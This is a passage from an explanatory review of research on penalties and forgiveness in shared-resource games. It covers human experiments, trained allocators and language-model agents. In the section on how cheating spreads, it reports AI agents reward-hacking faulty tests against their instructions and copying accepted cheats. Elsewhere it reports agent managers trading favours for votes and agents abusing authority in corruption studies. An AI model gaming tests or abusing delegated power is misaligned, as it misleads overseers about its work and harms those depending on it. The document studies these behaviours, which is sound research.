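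Defectors' average payoff never fell below that of cooperators. For example, a cooperator with ten neighbours, eight of whom cooperate, would receive 0.80 and pay 0.50, leaving 0.30. A defector with three cooperating neighbours would also get 0.30. Placing defectors in small neighbourhoods therefore limits what they can take from the group without leaving them poorer than cooperators.

McKee and colleagues describe this as encouragement in place of punishment, but under the definition used here, cutting a defector's links for defecting is a mild punishment, since the defector loses 0.10 a round for each lost link to a cooperator. The planner made more of these cuts towards the end. Its approach is better described as a small penalty that never becomes exclusion and leaves defectors as well off as everyone else.

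To test whether this approach was enough to explain the results, McKee and colleagues wrote a simplified rule that used only the players' latest choices and the round number. The rule recommended cutting a link between a cooperator and a defector 4.8 percent of the time in the first round and 72.2 percent in the last. With 224 new participants, it raised cooperation about as much as the trained planner did.

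The planner's networks had unusually many links, but the number of links alone did not explain its success. When another planner produced about as many links without regard to who had cooperated, cooperation fell over the game. It fell even faster under a planner that linked as many players as possible. Treating defectors gently worked only when the planner still treated them differently from cooperators.

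### A redistribution rule trained to win votes

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, trained an allocator to win the votes of virtual players. In the game, four players received new coins in each of ten rounds. One player always got 10, and the other three each got the same number, which was 10 or fewer. Coins that players put into a common fund grew by 60 percent, and the allocator divided the proceeds. Each group played under two allocators and then voted on which one to play under again for more money.

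The researchers compared the trained allocator with three rules from political philosophy. Suppose the richest player has 10 coins and gives 5, while the other three have 4 each and give them all. The 17 coins in the fund grow to 27.2. The last column shows how many players voted for the trained allocator over each rule, across all the distributions of coins tested.

| Rule | Richest player receives | Each of the others receives | Votes for the trained allocator |
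|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 6.8 | 6.8 | 66.2 percent |
| In proportion to coins given | 8.0 | 6.4 | 60.8 percent |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's coins given | 3.9 | 7.8 | 54.5 percent |

The trained allocator mostly followed the last of these rules, except that it returned almost nothing to players who gave less than about half of their coins. A player with 10 coins had to give about 5, while a player with 4 had to give only about 2. Judging contributions relative to what each recipient has avoids treating poor recipients as defectors because they have little to give. However, the allocator needs to know how much each recipient has. The game provided this information, but real recipients may hide it.

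The penalty was severe but short because the planner had no memory. Everyone received new coins in the next round, and players who gave enough of them got their normal payout again. When the coins were distributed most unequally, however, the trained allocator won only 47.4 percent of the votes against the third rule, and the difference was not significant.

Koster and colleagues trained 61 former players for about an hour to divide the fund and paid them £2 for each vote they won. In a test with 244 new players, 62.4 percent voted for the AI allocator over the human ones. The human allocators responded less to what players had contributed than the AI did. They were more reluctant to give the richest player a low payout, and they rewarded poorer players too little for giving most of their coins.

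Koster and colleagues concluded that people facing such dilemmas prefer rules that sanction free riders. The votes support this less than they appear to, because players may have voted for an allocator that paid most of them well, whatever they thought of its penalties. In pilot games, people's votes depended mostly on how much they had received relative to their coins, and the virtual voters' choices depended only on this.

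### Why defectors came back

All three planners gave defectors a chance to return to cooperating, but they differed in how much defectors lost first. The planner for the common pool cut them off completely for a few rounds, the vote-winning planner withheld one round's payout, and the network planner left them earning at least as much as cooperators.

Part of this difference comes from differences between the games. A defector in the common pool removes units that everyone needs in the next round. In the network, a defector's gain is limited by the number of neighbours, and taking from them now does not reduce what they can give later. The network planner's success is therefore poor evidence that a common pool could do without exclusion. Under the equal rule, which imposed no individual penalty, 95 percent of pools collapsed.

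It is harder to establish why the penalties worked in the common pool. They may have deterred defection. Nobody had told the players in the first experiment how the planner worked, but they could learn from the returns and shares on the screen. Surplus grew over three successive games, which fits deterrence but would also fit if players had learned that everyone earns more when everyone contributes. The planner also excluded some recent contributors, which made the connection between defection and penalty harder to learn.

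Incapacitation doesn't require defectors to learn anything. It is consistent with the planner treating defectors more harshly when the pool is low, and given the game's arithmetic, it is certain to bring some benefit as long as past returns predict future ones.

Koster and colleagues favour the explanation that the AI planner coaxes recipients into contributing by making generous offers before they have earned them. They report that the planner's offers were most closely related to what players returned in the same round, while the proportional rule's offers followed the previous round's returns. But players can return only what they have received, so a larger offer would usually lead to a larger return even if players were no more willing to contribute. A fairer test would be to give readmitted players large or small offers at random and compare the fractions they return.

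The evidence for coaxing is better in the network game. Cooperation rose even though defectors earned at least as much as cooperators on average and so had no immediate financial reason to change. McKee and colleagues suggest that people may have wanted to be fair or to conform to the cooperators around them. Defectors could also have expected to gain more links by cooperating. The experiment did not measure these motives separately.

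An operator's decisions depend on which of the three explanations is right. If the effect came mainly from deterrence, recipients need to know the penalty in advance. If it came from incapacitation, the allocator needs good predictions, but its rule could stay secret. If it came from coaxing, the size of the first share after an exclusion matters more than the length of the exclusion, and a token share would waste the opportunity.

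### Small stakes and perfect records

The players in all three studies were online volunteers who took part for less than an hour. Those in the common-pool and voting experiments came only from the United Kingdom and the United States. In the common-pool game, keeping 36 more units was worth about 29 pence. People who depend on a resource might respond more strongly to exclusion, or be unable to wait out even one round of it. Koster and colleagues also left out the roughly 10 percent of games in which a player dropped out, whereas a real allocator has to deal with recipients who disappear. Oin and colleagues have extended the common-pool game to large networks, but only with simulated players.

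The planners also knew exactly what everyone had contributed. No experiment tested them with the false records that made peer punishment so harmful. Under the pool-dependent rule, such errors would cost a player much or all of their share. At a pool of 190, a player whose return went unrecorded would get about 15 units instead of the normal 48 or so. At 160, the same error would exclude the player until the pool recovered.

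In the game, the pool ran low only because players kept too much. A drought empties a reservoir and ruins harvests at the same time, so many farmers would be unable to contribute just when the pool-dependent rule was harshest. None of the virtual players used to train planners was unable to contribute.

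## Simulations in which AI agents share, cheat and make the rules

The recipients in those experiments were people, but software also uses shared resources. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mentions programs that collected AI training data so aggressively that some small code-hosting sites went down. To study such recipients, researchers put language models into the games that economists use to study people. A model reads the rules and the history as text and replies with a contribution, a fine or a vote. Some researchers use these agents as cheap stand-ins for people, which works only if the two behave alike. But for an allocator that serves AI agents, the agents' own behaviour matters, whether or not it resembles people's.

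### Fines and rewards among language models

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, repeated the experiment by Gürerk and colleagues in which participants chose between a group with sanctions and one without. Seven copies of the same model played 15 rounds. In the group with sanctions, an agent could spend a token to give another agent 1 token or take away 3.

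| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Gave 5 tokens or fewer | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93 percent (at the end) | Close to none (at the end) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6 percent | None | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5 percent | None | 0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100 percent | None | 0.71 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48 percent | 51 percent | 0.08 |
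| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28 percent | 69 percent | 0.60 |

The bottom three are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The two o1 models often gave little or nothing, and o1-mini's stated reason was that nothing enforced cooperation in the group without sanctions. But o3-mini at medium effort never free-rode by this measure and mostly gave about half its tokens, so the result doesn't hold for every reasoning model. The o1-preview result comes from a single run, and all these models date from early 2025 or before.

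Every model used rewards more than punishments, whereas people did the opposite. A reward only moved a token from one agent to another, but a punishment destroyed four tokens, including the one the punisher spent, so even rare punishments lowered earnings noticeably. Llama's agents earned 46.8 tokens a round, but would have earned about 51 with the same contributions and no punishment. GPT-4o's agents contributed five tokens less than Llama's but earned more, at 48.1. The experiment can't show whether sanctions raised contributions, because the models that chose the group with sanctions may have been more cooperative anyway.

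*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) compared the same models with and without fines. Groups of four played the ten-round game from the 16-city study. The players were all Qwen 2.5 models, an open family, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The last two columns show how much more punishment a player received for each extra token contributed, so a positive number means that high contributors were punished more than low contributors.

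| Model size | Last-round contribution without fines | With fines | Extra punishment per token, all rounds | First round only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 9.8 | 9.5 | +0.07 | +0.13 |
| 1.5 billion | 13.0 | 10.8 | +0.62 | +1.41 |
| 3 billion | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| 7 billion | 15.6 | 13.6 | +0.54 | −0.54 |
| 14 billion | 12.5 | 10.3 | +0.41 | +1.04 |
| 32 billion | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 | −0.30 |

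Fines of any size failed to raise the models' contributions. In the human data that Teo used for comparison, fines raised last-round contributions from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens. Part of the difference between people and models comes from the games without fines, in which people's contributions fell steadily while the models' stayed level or rose. This left less of a decline for fines to prevent among the models, but it doesn't explain why the models' contributions fell with fines.

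The models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters punished high contributors from the first round, when revenge was not yet possible. Later fines were also almost unrelated to fines received in the previous round. The 32-billion model mostly punished low contributors, as a deterrent requires, but still gained nothing. Teo also called the fines "deductions", "fees" or "points", and found no consistent effect on contributions.

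Teo treats the findings on who was punished as provisional because they changed direction between model sizes and shifted with the wording. The program that read the models' answers also recorded a fine of zero whenever it couldn't interpret an answer, so the models punished more than was recorded. Neither problem affects the main comparison much, since it depends only on contributions. But all the models belong to one older family, and newer ones may respond differently.

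### One agent in charge of penalties

An AI allocator is closer to a manager than to a fellow player. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gave one of five agents this role in a public goods game. The manager saw every contribution and could spend 10 tokens a round on fines and 10 on rewards. Each token spent took three tokens from the target or gave it three. Without a manager, agents running on Grok 3 contributed something in 16 percent of cases, and agents running on Qwen Plus never did. With a manager, Grok agents contributed in 100 percent of cases and Qwen agents in 56 to 76 percent.

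Seyedin and colleagues credit enforcement for this, but only the agents with a manager could talk to each other. In a separate test where agents could talk but had no manager, Grok reached 95 percent and Qwen 62 percent. So most of the improvement probably came from communication, which also helped a great deal in Ostrom's experiments with people.

A better test used groups of different models, all of which could talk. Removing the manager lowered cooperation by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in groups that included Qwen, and by half a point in the only group without it. A manager seems to help mainly when a group contains agents that aren't persuaded by talking alone. This result needs caution because Seyedin and colleagues counted any contribution above zero as cooperation, even 1 token out of 20, which would be defection under most rules.

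The agent in charge may also abuse the position. When managers received a salary of 5 tokens a round, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok agents began offering private favours in return for votes. Claude and Qwen agents did so even without a salary, and GPT-4o agents hardly ever did. Agents broke slightly more promises when nobody could see who had imposed a fine, but each set-up had only five runs, so differences of two to four percentage points may be due to chance.

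In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026), Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru tested what agents do with more authority. They assigned models to institutions such as a treasury or a parliament, under three invented systems of government, and used another language model to check the transcripts for misconduct. The table shows the share of runs with at least one clear case of corruption, such as abusing authority or trading favours.

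| Model | "Communist" | "Socialist" | "Federal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 75 percent | 30 percent | 42 percent |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10 percent | 0 | 60 percent |
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion parameters | 90 percent | 80 percent | 70 percent |
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion parameters | 100 percent | 100 percent | 100 percent |

The labels describe simplified arrangements of power and oversight, not real countries. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru conclude that the structure of government usually matters more than the choice of model. Their figures don't clearly support this, because rates under the "communist" system range from 10 to 100 percent across models, and no single model's rates vary that much between systems. The results do show that an operator can't assume an agent with power over a budget will follow the rules it enforces.

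### Rules that agents write for themselves

In *Internal vs. External* (2026), Niranjani, Kumar and Tan asked whether agents would create a penalty if they could write their own rules. Groups of six agents could propose and vote on rules every ten turns. For comparison, the researchers ran an automated search for the rules that produced the best results in simulations, then imposed them on other groups.

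The search's final rules required every agent to contribute all its tokens and to spend 1 token to punish anyone who did not. In 30 runs across three games, the agents never proposed a rule that required them to punish others at their own expense. In the public goods game, groups under the imposed rules scored 0.472 on a scale that combined productivity, survival and harm, compared with 0.376 for groups that wrote their own.

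Niranjani and colleagues infer that self-governing agents are reluctant to penalise their own members, but their examples of the agents' rules include a 5 percent penalty for contributing too little. The agents were evidently willing to adopt a penalty but did not make members pay to impose it, and an AI allocator doesn't need members to pay either.

The imposed rules also stopped being useful when the game changed. In the original version, each token contributed grew to 1.5 tokens for the group. When the researchers reduced the return to 0.75, every contribution destroyed value, but the rules still required full contributions and punished agents for keeping their tokens. The score under these rules stayed at about 0.48, while scores rose to 0.536 for groups that wrote their own rules and to 0.513 for groups with no rules. An allocator with a fixed penalty could also keep punishing recipients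 for ignoring a requirement that no longer makes sense.

### Votes to exclude

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let agents permanently remove each other. Five agents shared a fishery for up to 12 rounds. Fish left in the lake doubled each round, up to the lake's capacity. Every agent needed seven units a round to survive. The agents could write laws as short computer programs, preview their effects and adopt them by majority vote. Laws could limit catches, move savings between agents, impose penalties or remove members.

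Rehm tested three levels of scarcity. In the first, the lake had a capacity of 100 and could supply 50 units a round when full, well above the 35 that five agents need. In the second, the capacity was 65, which left nothing to spare over the whole game. In the third, it was 56, and a full lake could supply only 28 units a round, exactly enough for four agents. The table shows how often a community lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving. Removed members did not count as having starved. Each figure comes from 40 runs, five for each of eight models.

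| Lake | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | 52.5 percent | 75.0 percent |
| No slack | 5.0 percent | 5.0 percent |
| Too small for five | 0 | 2.5 percent |

Laws seemed to help when fish were plentiful, although the difference was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for multiple comparisons. Under scarcity, laws made almost no difference, partly because the agents rejected most of those that would have reduced the number of agents to feed. Proposals whose preview named the agents to be removed made up 17 percent of all proposals, but only 1.6 percent of them passed, compared with 35 percent of proposed catch limits.

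These removals responded to scarcity as well as defection. An agent could take exactly its fair share and still be removed because the lake couldn't feed five. Removal for that reason isn't punishment as defined here, and it can't deter anything, because the agent did nothing it could have avoided. Rehm's results are therefore much stronger evidence about how agents approve exclusions than about how they treat defectors.

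Rehm took one law from a game and changed when its removal clause would take effect. When the law would remove an agent at once, the preview showed which agent, and 8 percent of votes were in favour. When removal would come only in a later round, the preview showed no removal, and 55 percent were in favour. Two thirds of the voters who saw the usual one-sentence summary mentioned the removal when explaining their votes, and showing voters the full program did not close the gap, so voters had not simply missed the clause.

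The timing of the removal affected support more than whether the victim was named. Support was 15 percent when the preview said that one unnamed agent would be removed immediately, and 33 percent when the removal was deferred but a note named the future victim. Agents were much less willing to approve a deferred removal if the note named them rather than another agent.

These agents accepted exclusion most readily before anyone had defected, which is when a deterrent has to be in place. But they may therefore approve a harsh rule that they would reject if they saw the first agent it excluded. An operator that uses AI agents to review a proposed penalty could show them which agents the penalty would have excluded in past rounds. Support for removing another agent also depended on due process. It fell by 28 percentage points when voters were told that removal required a documented violation,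 public evidence and a prior warning, none of which the law provided, but by only 10 points when they were told that the removed agent would not survive.

### Reserves, reasoning and shortages without cheating

Rehm tried three changes to the version with too few fish. One gave the community a reserve of 100 units, which raised the success rate from 2.5 to 27.5 percent and almost ended proposals to remove anyone. After the lake shrank, it supplied seven units a round less than five agents needed, so the reserve could have covered the shortage for 14 rounds. In ten of the 11 successful runs, all five agents survived. Communities still had to pass a law to share out the reserve, and most failed because they overfished or acted too late.

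Letting the models reason at length also raised the success rate to 27.5 percent, but all 11 successes involved removing members. In this version, 15 communities reached the last round, including four in which someone had starved. These 15 averaged about two surviving members, although the lake could feed four, so exclusion went much further than the shortage required. When one agent could pass laws alone, every proposed removal took effect, but only 15 percent of communities succeeded.

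A reserve limits the damage from forgiving defectors, as the full pool did in the experiments by Koster and colleagues. An operator with a reserve is also under less pressure to exclude recipients who have done nothing wrong.

A resource can also run out when no individual has broken a rule. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), four agents shared an energy reserve that renewed itself fastest at a moderate level. Each agent had instructions to keep its own electricity supply running and could not communicate with or punish the others. Models from OpenAI, Google and xAI all preserved the reserve when their combined demand stayed within its fastest rate of renewal. When demand was 20 percent above that rate, they requested on average 1.21 times what the reserve could replace, and it fell below its most productive level within five to seven rounds.

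In the researchers' calculations, agents that cared only about their own supply still preserved the reserve when they valued the next round at 0.95 of the current one, so selfishness doesn't explain the models' overuse. The models behaved as if they cared much less about the future. Punishing the worst offender would not help much if every agent draws too much, so an allocator would do better to cap total withdrawals. Agents this short-sighted would also be hard to deter with the threat of losing future shares.

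### Sharing on a network

Oin and colleagues simulated much simpler agents, which don't use language models. Each of the 50 agents has a pool that it shares with its direct neighbours, so agents with more neighbours belong to more pools. Agents contribute either to all their pools or to none, and tend to copy neighbours who earn more. At the start, half of the agents contribute.

| Rule for dividing each pool | Share of agents contributing | Gini coefficient |
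|---|---|---|
| Equal | Close to 0 | Close to 0 in most networks, because everyone is poor |
| In proportion to contributions | About 0.5 | About 0.65 |
| Learned planner | Nearly 1 | About 0.3 |

The planner's figures come from networks with a few very well-connected agents. In these networks, a Gini coefficient of 0.3 is close to the lowest possible. Even if everyone contributed and every pool were split equally, the coefficient would be about 0.28, because some agents belong to more pools than others. Under the proportional rule, there were about as many contributors at the end as at the start, and the excluded agents stayed in the poverty trap.

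The planner gave agents with two or three neighbours more than an equal split would have, and those with seven or more much less. Oin and colleagues turned this pattern into a simpler rule. Under this rule, a pool centred on an agent with few connections sometimes sets aside a larger part for that agent. Pools around moderately connected agents mostly reward contributions, with some equal sharing when their members are poor. Pools around the best-connected agents are shared more equally when their members are rich.

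The same penalty can therefore have very different effects. An agent with two neighbours belongs to three pools, so exclusion from one removes a third of its income sources. An agent with 19 neighbours would lose one source in 20. An allocator that sets the same length of exclusion for everyone may push the first agent into the poverty trap and hardly affect the second.

In runs of 20,000 steps on new networks, the simpler rule kept cooperation high on all four network types, while the learned planner's results got worse on two. The planner had also failed in all eight training runs without examples from existing rules, but succeeded in seven of eight with examples from the equal, proportional and pool-dependent rules. The simulation thus extends the pool-dependent rule of Koster and colleagues to networks but doesn't independently confirm it. People and language models may not copy richer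 neighbours as these agents do.

### How cheating spreads

One agent's defection can also change how others behave. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents on programming problems. Each problem came with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. Vaid told the agents not to get around the tests and to report any problem they couldn't solve. An agent cheated if it wrote code that passed the faulty test. The agents faced a choice similar to the one in a resource game, between following a rule and getting a better result by breaking it.

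Agents working alone cheated 7 percent of the time. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted. A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9 to 86 percent for its GPT-4.1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test all 84 times it could see an accepted cheat.

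Rejecting cheats did little to stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer turned down 171 of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents that then saw a rejected cheat in the record cheated too. When the record said that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat and penalised the cheater, the share of agents that copied it fell from 96 to 68 percent. Because the record reported the correction and the penalty together, it is unclear which of them worked. The agents also had little reason to fear a penalty, since nothing suggested that they would lose anything by it.

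Warnings worked better if they came early. In teams where one member had cheated but the system had not yet accepted the cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated if they got no warning from an honest teammate, 12 did after one warning and 2 after two. Once the system had accepted a cheat, 82 percent cheated despite a warning. In networks of 256 agents, where one agent cheated from the start, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

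These results count against leniency that looks like approval. If others see an allocator ignore a recipient's first defection, they may conclude that the rule doesn't matter. Vaid did not test recording the act as an excused violation, which would be closer to forgiveness and would not suggest to other agents that the system approves. Until someone tests this, an allocator of resources to AI agents should at least record an excused defection as a defection.

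A public penalty may deter other recipients, but a record that also shows how the defector cheated can teach them to do the same. Vaid suggests that agents copied cheats because seeing a cheat accepted looked like permission, and because the record gave them a method that worked. The second reason matters more when defection takes some skill, such as making an idle computing job look busy, than in a simple common pool, where anyone can defect by keeping their units. When skill is needed, an allocator could publish the penalty and the rule that was broken, but not the technique.

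Telling agents how the system checks compliance can encourage cheating. When told that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated without having seen anyone else do it. Among team members who saw an empty record and were not told this, 4 of 68 cheated. Allocators that publish their rules should expect some agents to try to score well on the measurement instead of making the contribution it is meant to measure.

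The habit often carried over to new tasks within the same conversation. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70 percent of agents cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 percent. An allocator could therefore readmit a defecting AI agent if its owner restarts it without its earlier history, which is not possible with a person. Restarting it would not help if the owner had told the agent to defect.

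Defection can also spread because defectors earn more. Willis and colleagues gave three models selfish or cooperative instructions for writing strategies to play sharing games. In simulated populations of 512, users tended to switch to the models and instructions that had earned others more. In larger groups, selfish instructions took over and earnings fell. The strategies were given only the number of players who had cooperated in the last round, so they could not single out defectors.

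### How far the results depend on prompts and models

A simulation can change one detail of a rule and hold everything else constant, as Rehm did in more than 2,300 votes on versions of the same law. This is hard to do with people, so simulations are useful for finding loopholes and unexpected effects. It is much less certain how common those effects would be elsewhere, because small changes can reverse the results. Under severe scarcity, 91 percent of agents voted for their own removal after reading a sentence about duty to the community, compared with 2.5 percent after reading one about self-interest.

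Researchers also differ in the goals they give the agents. Seyedin and colleagues told theirs to maximise their own earnings, while Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately gave theirs no goal. Differences in free-riding between studies may therefore come from the instructions rather than the sanctions. Results can also vary under the same instructions. In two experiments that Seyedin and colleagues ran under the same conditions, without a manager or any communication, Gemini 2.5 Flash contributed in 96 percent of cases in one and 55.5 percent in the other.

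Findings about one model may not hold for other models from the same developer either. The only Anthropic model Vaid tested never cheated, but Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats from teammates far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did. An operator that replaces the model behind its agents can't rely on tests of the old one.

Teo found that copies of one model tend to make similar choices, which also limits how well the agents can stand in for people. No combination of settings reproduced the spread of human contributions, though mixing different models and settings came closer. A group of near-identical agents can make a penalty look more or less effective than it would be among people, some of whom contribute without any threat while others defect whenever they can. Losses in the game also have no consequences for the models outside it, so a simulation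 can't show how a person would react to losing a month's income or whether they would accept the decision as fair.

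## Whether people accept a machine that punishes, and what could justify it

Operators of an allocator that serves people have to consider how those people react when a machine penalises them. Researchers have measured whether people would choose a machine to decide, whether they consider its decision fair, and whether they comply afterwards. These reactions do not always match. In one experiment, most people chose an algorithm but then rated its decisions as slightly less fair than a human's.

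### Choosing the machine

For that experiment, Chugunova and Luhan (2024), in *Ruled by robots*, recruited 212 participants, nearly all of them students. Players earned tokens from a coin toss, a counting task and a puzzle from an intelligence test, which stood for luck, effort and talent. In pairs, they then chose whether a person with no stake in the outcome or an algorithm would redistribute the tokens. If they disagreed, the choice was made at random. The algorithm imitated the decisions of 506 people in a survey. For example, when one player had earned 100 tokens through effort and the other none, 76 percent of those surveyed left the tokens where they were, so the algorithm did the same with a probability of 76 percent.

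The 192 players each made this choice six times, and they picked the algorithm in 64 percent of cases. Fear of bias does not seem to explain this preference. In some sessions, everyone could see which of two paintings the others preferred, a trivial difference that can make people favour their own side. Players chose the algorithm 64 percent of the time in those sessions and 63 percent of the time in sessions without this information. Players who had earned more than their partner through effort or talent were more likely to choose a human.

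The algorithm represented the views of several hundred people, while the human decided alone, so players may have been choosing majority opinion over one person's. The experiment also had no defectors, so it tested views on redistribution rather than punishment.

*Judged by Robots* (Locci and Massoni, 2025) studied actual penalties. In each of 20 rounds, four players received 200 points each for a public goods game, while a fifth was an outside observer. Anyone who contributed less than 200 had to accept a penalty and chose whether the computer or the observer would impose it. In one version, the penalty was the same either way. In another, the observer chose between a mild and a severe penalty, while the computer picked one at random. A player who contributed only 100 points gained 50 by holding back the rest, then lost 95 under the mild penalty or 150 under the severe one.

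Violators preferred the computer when they had broken the rule badly and were uncertain how severe the penalty would be. They may have chosen it mainly to protect their points, not because they liked machines. The computer was severe half the time, so a player who cared only about points would choose it whenever they expected the observer to be severe more often. People who had contributed very little had reason to expect an angry observer.

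Both experiments involved small sums. In nationally representative surveys from six countries, reported in 2025, most scenarios involved serious risks, and a strong majority preferred human decision-makers. The possibility of a mistaken accusation may also affect acceptance. In *Expectations of how machines use individuating information and base-rates* (English, Denison and Friedman, 2022), participants expected computer judges to find defendants guilty on limited evidence more often than human judges would. Locci and Massoni's players had no reason to worry about this, because the computer knew exactly what they had contributed.

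### Finding the penalty fair

Chugunova and Luhan's players later rated each redistribution on a seven-point scale. After adjustment for the outcome, they rated human decisions about a quarter of a point higher than machine decisions for both fairness and satisfaction. The fairness result is fragile, because the difference was about half as large and not statistically significant in a regression that did not compare each player's ratings with one another. Players' ratings did not depend on whether they got the kind of decision-maker they had chosen.

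Players cared far more about whether a decision followed a recognisable principle, such as equal shares or rewarding effort. They rated decisions that followed none 1.4 points less fair, whether the algorithm or a human had made them. The algorithm made such decisions 13 percent of the time and humans 3 percent, because the algorithm drew separately for each type of token. Players did not mark a decision down for following a principle other than their own. These results fit the finding by Koster and colleagues that players preferred the simple pool-dependent rule to the trained planner.

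In Locci and Massoni's experiment, violators rated human and computer penalties about equally fair, except when a human observer could have been severe but chose the mild penalty. Violators rated that penalty fairer than the same one from the computer. Solda and Villeval similarly suggested that short exclusions seemed forgiving only if the group could have chosen longer ones. An AI allocator's leniency may therefore earn less goodwill than a person's, even when recipients lose the same amount.

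Procedure can make up for some of this. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, found that ordinary people considered proceedings before an AI judge less fair than those before a human. The gap narrowed when the AI judge gave people a hearing and its decisions were easier to interpret.

### Complying afterwards

People can expect a machine's penalty to deter more than a judge's without finding it fairer. Grolleau, Mungan and Mzoughi (2024), in *Perceptions of Justice*, gave 209 people a short story about an offender sentenced by either a judge or an AI program. The offender had either refused to pick up dog waste and got two hours of community service, or started a fire and got a year in prison. Participants thought the AI's sentence would discourage the offence more, but the difference was significant only in the dog waste story, where fairness ratings did not differ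 significantly. The participants were a convenience sample of students' acquaintances, and they were predicting what other people would do.

In *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners* (Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2025), nearly 2,000 people played 20 rounds of a public goods game in groups of four. The researchers told some groups that their partners were machines, although every player was human, so any difference came from what players believed. The table shows how much less people contributed when they thought all their partners were machines.

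| What players could do after each round | Shortfall with supposed machines, in tokens (95 percent confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| See only the group's total | 2.4 to 4.0 |
| See each contribution | 1.5 to 5.8 |
| See each contribution and reward | 2.2 to 5.9 |
| See each contribution and punish | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| See each contribution and reward or punish | −1.5 to 2.3 |

The option to punish raised contributions by about the same amount whether players thought their partners were humans or machines, even though players used only 2 to 4 percent of their opportunities to punish.

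Only the combination of rewards and punishments closed the gap. Having both raised contributions by 1.8 tokens in groups with supposed machines, compared with having just one. In the other groups, contributions fell by 1 token, which was not statistically significant but helped narrow the gap. Makovi and colleagues noticed that people who thought they were playing with machines often contributed less after receiving several rewards, as if testing how little they could get away with. They stopped doing this when punishment was also possible. The researchers found this pattern only after looking at the data, so it needs a separate test.

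A machine's presence in the group does not always reduce cooperation. In *Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026), 236 people played in groups of three with a program labelled either human or AI. The label made no significant difference to cooperation, and the data rule out an effect of more than about 4 tokens in 100. Makovi and colleagues likewise found no shortfall in cooperation when players thought that only one or two of their three partners were machines. When an AI allocates resources, the other recipients may all still be people, and a recipient who defects then knowingly takes from them.

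A trial by researchers at Wuhan University comes closer to an AI allocator's position. Bai, Wei and Xue (2023), in *Digital punishment*, planned to have players rate one another, train a model on the ratings, and deduct earnings from players the model scored low. They expected AI scores to make sanctions more effective, but to weaken cooperation if nothing was at stake. They later renamed the trial *Endogenous AI-tocracy* and added a second experiment in which groups vote on whether to adopt the scoring system and vote again halfway through. The trial's registry entry, last updated in September 2024, lists it as completed but gives no results. The design could show whether people who vote for a machine that punishes also contribute more under it. But a model trained on players' ratings could learn their hostility towards high contributors.

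### Two recipients with the same record

Even if most recipients accept a penalty, it may not be justified, since they can gain from a wrongful exclusion.

Suppose two farmers each receive 50 units from the common pool and return nothing, although the rule requires them to return 36. One could have returned the 36 units but kept everything, while the other planted as usual and lost the crop to hail. The allocator records the same thing for both, but four common justifications for penalties treat the two farmers differently.

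*Deterrence* justifies a penalty only by the defections it prevents. The threat of three rounds of exclusion would make defection unprofitable for the unwilling farmer. No threat could have saved the other farmer's crop, but the threat of exclusion might persuade farmers to take precautions where they can.

In the earlier calculations, the allocator can excuse recipients who can't pay without lengthening the penalty for everyone else, even if its hardship check is rather unreliable. This weakens an objection that a defender of equal penalties might raise, that unwilling farmers will falsely claim hail damage if the allocator excuses it. If 5 percent of willing recipients can't pay in any given round and the allocator punishes them too, exclusion has to last four rounds to deter defection. If the allocator excuses them, four rounds are still enough as long as no more than 29 percent of unwilling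 defectors get away with a false excuse.

Deterrence also requires the penalty to depend on what people do. Sigstad (2022) considers a machine-learned rule that punishes people according to their fixed characteristics. If those characteristics determine who profits from crime, the rule always punishes one type of person and never the other. Nobody then has a reason to obey the law, so in equilibrium everyone commits crime. An allocator that withheld water from farms because they resembled past defectors would have the same flaw.

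*Desert* justifies a penalty by what the recipient did, and only if they were to blame. On this view, only the unwilling farmer could deserve a penalty, not the unable one. A contribution record cannot distinguish them, and it is least informative in hard times. If 5 recipients in 100 are unwilling and 5 percent of the rest are unable, about half of those who return nothing are blameless. If a drought leaves 30 percent of the willing recipients unable to pay, the blameless share rises to 85 percent.

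A penalty also should not be more severe than the defector deserves. In the earlier example, deterrence required 15 rounds of exclusion instead of three when the allocator caught only a quarter of defections. But a defector's act is no worse because others went uncaught. One could reply that a farmer who knew the rule accepted the risk, though this assumes that the farmer had a real choice.

When people punish, they seem to consider whether punishment works as well as whether it is deserved. *Ostracism and fines in a public goods game with accidental contributions* found that players chose the type of punishment partly based on whether earlier punishment had changed the target's contributions.

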